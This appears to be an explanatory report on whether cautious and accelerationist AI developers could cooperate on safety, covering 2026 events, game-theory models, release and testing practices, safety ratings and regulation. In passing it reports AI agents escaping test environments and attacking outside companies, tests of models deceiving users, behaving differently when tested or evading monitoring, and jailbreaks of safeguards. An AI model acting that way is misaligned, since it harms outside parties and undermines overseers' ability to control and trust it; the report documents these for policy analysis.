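# Could AI companies form a safety coalition? Cooperation between cautious and accelerationist developers

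## Which companies are involved and what they could agree on

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. About ten companies fit that description, nearly all in the United States and China, and they compete for the same customers, researchers and computer chips. During 2026 the heads of several of them said publicly that the whole industry should slow down. In theory any leading company could do so at any time, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), but each has reason to worry about what its rivals would do in the meantime. A law could bind them all at once, but legislatures are slow, as Dario Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The remaining option is a coalition, in which two or more developers accept a common constraint or share safety work, with or without a formal agreement.

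### The developers

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021, and Amodei runs it. According to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), its newest top-range models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations working in those fields must apply for Mythos. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) describes Amodei as the industry's most prominent advocate of a slower pace. Basu also reported on Anthropic's leaked share prospectus, which set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

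OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, put off the company's stock-market listing in September 2026, citing unfinished safety work. At the time, the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and makes the Gemini models. Google can fund it from advertising profits, an option OpenAI and Anthropic don't have. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, is also chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

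Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is run by Mark Zuckerberg. It became known in AI for releasing open weights, the trained parameters of its models, so that anyone could run or modify them. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is Elon Musk's AI company and makes the Grok models. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest corporate backer for years. It trains its own models and sells other companies' models through its cloud service.

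The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba (the Qwen models) and Moonshot AI (the Kimi models). Many of their models have open weights, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that these models were closing the gap with American ones. The American chief executives publicly supported a slowdown in September, but Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, saw no similar shift in China.

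Nvidia, led by chief executive Jensen Huang, matters because it designs most of the chips on which these companies train their models. It sells to nearly all of them, and would presumably sell fewer chips if they slowed down.

### Cautious and accelerationist positions

A cautious developer publicly favours binding safety rules or a slower pace, while an accelerationist developer publicly favours faster development and few rules specific to AI. Both terms describe a position on a particular issue much better than they describe a company.

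OpenAI backed two open letters from July 2026, siding with Nvidia on open weights and with Anthropic on the pace of AI development. Microsoft organised the first, dated 24 July, in defence of open weights. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia, and that OpenAI added its name later. Anthropic did not sign, but said three days after the letter that it had never advocated a ban on open-weights models. In the second letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading developers asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi), and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording.

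Senior figures at Meta have taken different positions. Its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed a White House draft for a regulator run jointly by government and industry, and the draft stalled, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of reporting by The Information. Musk signed a letter in 2023 asking for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and announced xAI a few months later. Even Anthropic is hard to classify. On 4 June 2026 it called for a mechanism for pausing AI development worldwide. Five days later it launched Fable 5, which was more capable than any model it had previously made generally available, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

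A company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still see no point in doing so alone, so none of this has to be hypocrisy. But it does mean that a list of cautious companies is a poor guide to which companies would join which agreements. For example, two developers that disagree about open weights might easily agree about inspections.

### Forms of cooperation, by what members give up

Of the things companies could agree on, sharing safety findings requires the least sacrifice. A developer that discovers a dangerous behaviour in its model, or a better way of testing for one, tells the others, and gives up some secrecy and perhaps some reputation. Developers already have plenty to share. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all disclosed tests in which their models reached systems outside the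 test environment. In the most serious case, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that every frontier developer should act as if that incident had happened to itself.

Under common standards, members also give up the right to decide alone what is safe enough. The standards might set which tests a model has to pass before release, how to report accidents, or who may act as an auditor. A developer that already has strict rules gives up almost nothing by signing, and may even gain if the standards slow its competitors, which is one reason to look closely at who drafts them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the three companies plan to model the body on the organisation that oversees brokers in the United States.

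Inspection requires companies to give up much more secrecy. Rivals inspecting each other would see each other's methods, so most proposals give the job to outsiders. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, independent inspectors with "ongoing, employee-like access" to the company, which in practice means an office, an access badge and a company laptop. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei cites the precedent of banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other companies, and Altman said that OpenAI would follow.

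A limit on pace is the first form of agreement that affects the product itself. Members develop more slowly so that safety work can keep up, whether by capping the computing power they use, spacing out new models, or restricting how far AI systems may do the research that produces their successors. Amodei insists that companies would still train models, but would take the time to make them safe and have outside evaluators confirm it. Unlike sharing findings, a pace limit depends on inspection, because outsiders cannot see how fast a company's unreleased models are improving.

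A pause is the extreme case of pacing, in which development stops entirely. It can be voluntary or compulsory; Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed for a law that would force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. The value of a pause depends on what people do with the time. Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the systems of the time were too weak to act coherently in the world or deceive anyone, so researchers could learn little about those dangers by studying them. Researchers can learn more from current models, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. People who doubt that safety researchers would use the time well have much less reason to want a pause, however large they think the danger is.

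The most far-reaching agreement would be for one company to stop competing and help another build AGI. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to do this if a safety-conscious rival came close first. The promise is only useful if OpenAI is willing to recognise, when the time comes, that a rival is both ahead and trustworthy.

Amodei ranks possible agreements between governments in a similar way. A ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on. The hardest would be a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves.

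### Two games

Two small models of the problem come from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In each model, two developers, A and B, each choose to hold back or race. "Holding back" can stand for any of the more demanding forms of cooperation. Each cell shows A's points, then B's, and more points are better.

The better-known model is the prisoner's dilemma:

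| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 points by holding back too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing therefore earns A one more point whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each by holding back. Trust does not help here, because a developer that is certain its rival will hold back still gains by racing. A penalty of more than one point for racing, from a regulator or from angry customers, would change the payoffs so that holding back was the better choice whatever the other side did.

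The second model is the assurance game, also called the stag hunt after a story by Rousseau. In the story, hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them might leave to chase a hare.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The only change is that the 3 and the 4 have swapped places, so each developer now does best when both hold back. A prefers to hold back if B does, but still does better to race if B races. A's choice therefore depends on the probability, *p*, that it assigns to B holding back. Holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. The two are equal, at 2.5 points, when *p* is one half, and above that holding back is better. At 70% holding back is worth 3.1 against 2.7 for racing, and at 30% it is worth 1.9 against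 2.3. Two developers with identical interests can therefore end up with 4 points each or 2 points each, depending only on what they expect of each other.

The 50% threshold depends on the payoffs in this example. If being left behind were worth 0 points instead of 1, A would need to be two-thirds sure that B would hold back. Cooperation is also harder with more players. Suppose a developer has five rivals, and any one of them can spoil the result by racing. If the rivals decide independently, each must be about 87% likely to hold back for there to be an even chance that all five do.

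Slowing down alone is the worst outcome in both tables, so the risk of defeat for a company or country that does so, which led Axios to call the situation "the classic prisoner's dilemma", does not show which game the companies are playing. The games differ in how a developer values racing alone while its rival holds back. A developer has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma if it would rather race alone than slow down together, because it expects the winner to own an immensely profitable technology and keep control of it. It has the payoffs of the assurance game if it thinks a hurried winner may well build something it cannot control. Cautious and accelerationist positions differ largely on what racing alone would lead to. Public statements do not reveal which game a developer is playing, since in either game it gains when its rival holds back and so has a motive to praise restraint.

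The two kinds of developer can also face each other, A with the payoffs of the assurance game and B with those of the prisoner's dilemma. B races whatever A does. A can work this out, so it races too, and each gets 2 points, although A would have had 4 and B 3 if both had held back. Even if B does not have these payoffs, A races if it thinks B is more likely than not to race. A developer may therefore race even if its caution is sincere. A coalition between the two camps has to reassure the developers that would hold back if others did, and change the payoffs of those that would race anyway.

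### June to December 2026

On 4 June Anthropic called for a global pause mechanism, and on 9 June it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Government directives later forced it to pull models from both lines, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026). On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into outside companies, according to Axios. The open-weights letter followed on 24 July and *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed within nine hours, according to Berkowitz. OpenAI spoke publicly about the planned standards body on 15 September. On 18 September plaintiffs in a California federal court accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow down, according to AsiaOne's *Lawsuit says Anthropic,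 OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). On 29 September those four companies, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety pledge. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The founders of the standards body hoped to launch it by the end of December or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

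## How cautious and accelerationist developers build and release models

Both cautious and accelerationist developers spend most of their money training the most capable models they can afford and selling access to them. They differ in how they justify this, how much they test a new model before release, how soon and how widely they release it, and whether they publish its weights. Individual companies often differ from each other more than the two camps do.

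### Whether to be at the frontier

A company that warns of catastrophe from AI has to justify building it in a way that a company expecting mostly good does not, and Anthropic has given much the same reason since its founding. Amodei calls its approach a "middle way" between building AI recklessly fast and not building it, which would forgo the benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian states. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) claims that a careful company can make the whole industry safer through better research, influence on other companies' practices, and authority in public debate.

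The point about research is the easiest to defend. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023) argued that many serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety techniques work only on large models. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, adds that people who don't build AI every day badly underestimate how often neat theories about its behaviour turn out to be wrong. Researchers need access to a frontier model to study it, but they can have that access without working for a company that competes to build one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists alignment tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, neither of which trains frontier models. Developers still have an advantage, because outsiders need their permission and seldom see the training process. Embedded evaluators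 would reduce that advantage.

Amodei calls the influence on other companies the "Race to the Top", and it works mainly through recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Amodei writes that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes exert similar pressure.

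The history of safety frameworks fits this account. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024 and Meta in February 2025. But governments were asking for such policies during the same period, so the order of publication doesn't show how much the companies imitated each other. Companies can also copy each other in weakening their commitments. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. In some cases, the companies made the pledge depend on what competitors do.

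Amodei's September essay won the support of three rival company heads within hours, which an outside critic could hardly have done. But people who already distrust the industry may give an insider's warning less weight. When Anthropic asked in June for the option of a worldwide pause, Scientific American ran the headline *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives encourage a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning that race and was preparing to sell shares on the promise of a $30 trillion market. Karpf concludes that AI companies should not regulate AI companies.

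The usual objection to this argument is that a careful company at the frontier still adds a competitor there. Amodei partly concedes this, saying that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence. If even the best current practices are badly inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, the gain in safety is not worth the faster race to superintelligence. Mowshowitz also asks why Anthropic has to lead, since Amodei accepts that a company in second place can still set an example, though with less force.

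Some evidence supports the reply. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced ones (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). Anthropic's models had become the ones to beat. The industry's history also supports the reply, since three attempts to create a more responsible developer each added a competitor. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they did not trust Google to develop AI safely. People who had lost confidence in OpenAI's approach to safety left and founded Anthropic, and Musk presented SpaceXAI as a safer alternative to both OpenAI and Google.

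That doesn't settle whether Anthropic has done more good than harm. If its example cut the industry's total risk by 20%, a 25% increase from the extra haste would cancel the gain, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Nobody has measured either effect. Anthropic probably added less haste than it would have by starting the race, since OpenAI and Google were already in it. But if Anthropic is now in front, it probably added more than the reply's critics allow. Amodei says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it does not.

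### When to release a model, and to whom

The clearest case of a developer holding back a finished product is Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times.

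Anthropic gave the model to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It also offered up to $100 million in free usage. This would let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers had comparable tools. Anthropic expected similar capabilities to spread soon, so any head start would be short.

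Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic put a model of the same class, Fable 5, on general sale. Like their 5.2 successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differed only in their safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers screened users' requests to Fable. If a request concerned hacking, biology or chemistry, or looked like an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing one, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Approved security organisations could use Mythos 5, in which Anthropic had lifted the hacking safeguards, and the company planned similar access for selected biologists.

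The arrangement let Anthropic sell a dangerous model widely while withholding some of its dangerous abilities. Anthropic said its priority was to release Fable safely "as soon as we could", even if the safeguards blocked many harmless requests. It released the model first and promised to make the classifiers more precise later, whereas a company determined to slow down could have spent the summer refining them before release.

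The government soon issued directives, citing national security, that forced Anthropic to withdraw both models. The models returned around 1 July. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier in Fable blocked more than 99% of attempts to use the jailbreak that had prompted the government's action. A jailbreak is a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards. By the launch of Fable 5.2 in November, Anthropic was charging $8 per million input tokens (the chunks of text used to measure usage), compared with the $25 it had set for Mythos Preview once Glasswing participants' free credits ran out. In seven months, a capability that Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release had become widely available, with safeguards and at a much lower price.

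OpenAI's releases followed a similar pattern, though not always by choice. According to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted time to assess the model, then released it to the public on 9 July. The next model, GPT-6 Astra, was the first that OpenAI placed at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused Astra about a month before its launch, when the model triggered the company's safety protocols. The April 2025 version of the framework may explain the pause, because it required OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

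Gulf News reported in *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that Astra went first to selected cybersecurity and business customers. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, wrote that paying ChatGPT users would get it over the following week. The restricted stage therefore lasted days, compared with nine weeks between Mythos Preview and Fable 5. The shorter interval doesn't prove that OpenAI took less care, since it could learn from the earlier launches and the release followed a month's pause. But OpenAI was promoting the speed of its progress nine days before Amodei's call for a slowdown, which Altman endorsed.

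Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI have sometimes released a model before publishing evidence about its safety. Google made an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card, a short report on testing and known limits, about three weeks later. SpaceXAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without one. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called the company's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and SpaceXAI published a model card in August. A company that publishes late may still have run the tests, but customers and outside researchers cannot tell until the model is already in use.

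### Testing and safeguards before release

Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to attack its classifiers. They tested for more than 1,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a much shorter test, and Anthropic released the model anyway. It argued that preventing every jailbreak is probably impossible, and that the practical aim is to make them slow and costly enough for the company to catch people using them. To help catch them, it began keeping 30 days of traffic, including business customers' traffic.

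OpenAI's tests of Astra covered much more than misuse. Evaluators checked whether the model obeyed restrictions and whether it deceived users in coding work, whether it behaved differently when it recognised a test, and whether people could still follow its reasoning when it tried to avoid monitoring. Most of these tests would have made little sense a few years ago, because models could not have done what was being tested.

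Companies' own reports are hard to compare because each company chooses its own tests. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, therefore attacked four models under identical conditions and measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while those on SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to break.

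Six weeks after FAR.AI published this, the heads of all four companies publicly supported slowing down. Two of the companies were then selling models whose safeguards against helping to make weapons had cost less to defeat than a cheap phone. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences that some developers already use. Google and SpaceXAI had not matched those defences. This is a problem for the Race to the Top, which should work best on practices that a rival has already shown to be feasible.

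### Whether to publish the weights

Fable's safeguards depend on Anthropic running the model on its own computers or its partners', where every request passes through the classifiers. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can leave out the classifiers and retrain the model not to refuse requests. Publishing weights is the one release decision a company can't reverse, because it can't withdraw downloaded copies the way Anthropic withdrew Fable in June.

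Anthropic has never published the weights of a Claude model. Google keeps the weights of Gemini secret but publishes those of a family of smaller models called Gemma. OpenAI released two open-weights models in August 2025, both weaker than its best. Before releasing them, it tested how much harm an attacker could do with them by retraining them for biological and cyber misuse. In the same month, SpaceXAI published the weights of Grok 2.5, which Musk described as its best model of the previous year.

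Meta went furthest among the American companies. It released the weights of its Llama 4 models in April 2025, and Zuckerberg had argued for years that the whole industry should do the same. But in *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter published that July, he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". So the American companies disagree less in practice than the letters of summer 2026 suggest. Most of them release the weights of some models, but few release those of their best model on the day they start selling it. The leading developers that do are mainly Chinese.

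*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weights models ranked worst in an independent tracker of how models behave as autonomous agents. The ranking doesn't show that publishing weights makes a model behave badly, because several leading makers of open models also publish little about their safety work and might do no better with closed models.

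### The case for speed

In October 2023, Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the best-known statement of the accelerationist position. Its central moral claim is that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". Andreessen lists car crashes, pandemics and accidental deaths in war among the harms that AI could prevent. If regulators hold back a technology that could have saved people, he regards their deaths as killings. The manifesto's main historical example is nuclear power. He thinks excessive caution stopped countries from building reactors on a large scale, and that the world has been worse off ever since.

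Amodei shares the premise about medicine. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. At launch, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had made parts of its drug-design work about ten times faster. On the same day, it set Fable to pass most biology and chemistry questions to a weaker model, a precaution that deprived biologists outside the approved group of useful help.

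Two people can agree completely about what AI will do for medicine and still disagree about delaying it, because they disagree about what safety researchers would achieve with the extra time. About 60 million people die each year. If the AI available a year from now could prevent 1% of those deaths, a one-year delay would result in 600,000 more deaths. But if the extra year of safety work lowered the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by 0.01 percentage points, it would save an average of 800,000 of the eight billion people alive.

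An accelerationist can fairly object that the deaths from disease are certain, while the hundredth of a percentage point is a guess, and that such guesses can justify almost any delay. The cautious side's best answer is that pacing need not delay medicine by nearly as much as the calculation assumes. Researchers can keep using existing models, and most of the steps in testing a drug on patients do not require a better model.

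Huang makes a different argument, about how engineers learn to make things safe. At a conference in Paris in June 2025, he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI, and that companies should develop it in the open rather than ask the public to trust work done in private. On the podcast *No Priors* in January 2026, he complained that constant talk of doom was scaring people away from the investments that would make AI safer and more useful. In this view, safety comes from money, customers and repeated improvement, as it did with aircraft and cars, and a developer that holds back its product takes longer to discover its faults.

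The launch of Fable 5 supports Huang on this point. Anthropic had tested the model at length, but it developed the classifier that stopped the jailbreak only in the weeks after launch, and after a government order. OpenAI has long given a similar reason for releasing models in stages. But learning from use depends on the mistakes being small and reversible. In the weeks around New Year 2026, Grok users produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people, including minors. xAI tightened its restrictions in January, after regulators in several countries had intervened. Use revealed the problem, but only by harming people who had never agreed to take part in the test. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a swarm of misbehaving agents could take over computers across the internet, and that failure would be too harmful to risk for the sake of learning from it.

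In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a July 2024 essay, Zuckerberg argued that publishing weights keeps power over AI from being concentrated in a few companies and lets many people inspect the systems for faults. He also argued that if everyone has models of about the same quality, governments and large institutions can keep criminals who misuse them in check, because they can run many more copies. In the letter on superintelligence a year later, he extended his concern about power to people's lives, arguing that each person should have a powerful AI that serves their own aims, instead of living on what a central system produces.

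Some cautious developers also worry about concentrated power. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* includes a "rogue corporate actor" among those who might use AI to seize power, and a few cautious companies would clearly be concentrating power if they agreed among themselves who may build the strongest models. Zuckerberg's answer on misuse is less convincing for cybersecurity, because defenders have to fix every important flaw and install the fixes on millions of machines, while an attacker needs only one flaw that remains open. Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders time to make those fixes, and they would have had none if Anthropic had published the weights in April. Openness also helps both men's businesses. Nvidia sells more chips if more companies can build and run models, and Meta's free models weaken competitors that depend on selling theirs. Amodei has a financial interest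 too, since Anthropic plans to sell shares, but none of these interests is a reason to dismiss the arguments.

### Independent ratings of safety practice

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is the broadest comparison of what companies do. The institute is a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a voluntary company survey. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators. The institute then averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points, a C 2 and an F 0. The table gives the results, including those for four of the six areas.

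| Company | Score | Grade | Grade in December 2025 | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C+ | C | D | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | D+ | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F | D- | F | D |
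| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | D- | F | D |
| SpaceXAI | 0.65 | F | D | D- | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not rated | F | F | F | D- |

Anthropic ranks first, as its public position would suggest, but with a C+. The industry is weakest on existential safety, meaning plans for keeping control of much more powerful systems, which cautious developers say matters most. Meta has overtaken SpaceXAI, contrary to what their leaders' public positions would suggest. Musk has twice backed calls to slow down, yet the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at SpaceXAI and no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions. Zuckerberg opposed the White House's draft plan for a regulator, but Meta's grade rose after it published a fuller safety framework. A company head's statements about the pace of AI are therefore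 a weak guide to what the company does.

The reviewers also looked at who can stop a release. At OpenAI, senior executives can overrule the internal safety advisory group. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear whether any internal body can halt a release without top management's agreement. The reviewers asked Anthropic to restore its earlier pledge on pausing. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the findings as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to weaken before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

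The letter grades make some differences look larger than they are. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C, but it missed a C+ by only 0.02, and SpaceXAI missed a D- by 0.05. With seven reviewers, one slightly higher grade could have changed either result. The index also favours companies that disclose more, because ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing and reviewers can give little credit for good work that a company keeps to itself. The Future of Life Institute is not neutral, since it organised the 2023 pause letter, and some of the reviewers campaign for stricter rules. That could make the grades harsh overall, though it doesn't obviously explain how the companies rank.

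The reviewers considered evidence only up to 3 June 2026, six days before the launch of Fable 5, so the grades don't cover Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra or the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. The scores describe how a company organises and reports its safety work and which risks it tests for. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that they don't certify how safely a model performs in use. Google DeepMind, for example, has the same C+ for risk assessment as Anthropic and OpenAI, but its safeguards failed in FAR.AI's test while theirs held.

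## How they differ over regulation and politics

A company can score an F on the AI Safety Index without breaking any federal law. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, and Congress has been considering whether to copy or override them. Cautious developers want governments to require safety tests and have the power to stop a dangerous release. Accelerationist companies and investors want one light set of national rules. Since August 2025, people on both sides have spent heavily on elections, sometimes against each other's candidates.

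### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

Anthropic at first asked for fairly little regulation. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that in 2024 the company gave tentative support to an amended version of SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI that the governor then vetoed. Anthropic later backed three narrower laws, SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois, which require the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents. Amodei says Anthropic started with disclosure because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take. A detailed law written then, he argues, could easily have required pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Published test results would help legislators write a better one later.

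The Illinois law goes furthest. From January 2028, frontier developers that earn more than $500 million must hire an outside auditor every year, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that the RAISE Act once contained a similar requirement, which was removed during months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. The technology lobby also fought the Illinois bill, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not join it.

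The auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety framework. A company that promises little can therefore pass easily, and several leading developers have recently been promising less. The fines are also small. The law firm Latham & Watkins puts the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of $65 billion a year by August (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*), so the higher fine would equal about 24 minutes of its revenue.

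By June 2026 Amodei thought disclosure was no longer enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on 10 June, he took as his model the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify an airliner before it can carry passengers and can ground it later. Amodei wants qualified outsiders to test every AI model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release if the results showed an unacceptable risk. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described these ideas as far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

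In the accompanying *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) is more tentative about the power to block releases. Developers would have to publish a risk report every six months, show an independent evaluator the unredacted version, and report serious incidents within 15 days. An agency could fine a company, forbid it to release further models until it had corrected a violation, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. But Anthropic presents these remedies as options, and says legislators could make the agency go to court for each one or start with lighter measures. Under most of the options, a company could release a model first and face action afterwards, whereas in aviation a new aircraft design needs approval before it enters service.

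OpenAI has changed its position several times. In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license the most capable models. The company opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and in 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead. On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law that would require testing before release.

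*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reviews each provision of the blueprint. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, would test each model but could not block it, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. How well the requirement works would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing. OpenAI also wants Congress to turn the three state laws into a federal one and then bar states from regulating the same risks (preemption). Khan worries most that Congress can preempt state laws with a single vote, while the tests and the auditing profession may take years to develop. In the meantime, developers would answer neither to the states nor to a working federal system.

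Anthropic would accept federal preemption of state laws only if the federal law were at least as strict as Anthropic's own proposals, and only for the subjects that law covered. Congress may well offer the industry preemption in exchange for federal regulation. According to *US Federal* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026), the bipartisan Great American AI Act, a discussion draft, would preempt certain state laws and require outside audits of frontier developers.

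### The case for fewer rules

David Sacks, an investor who was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, calls the agency Amodei wants "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He expects models would wait a long time for its approval while Chinese developers, who would not need it, catch up. He also thinks AI is too powerful to leave in the hands of a few companies and the government.

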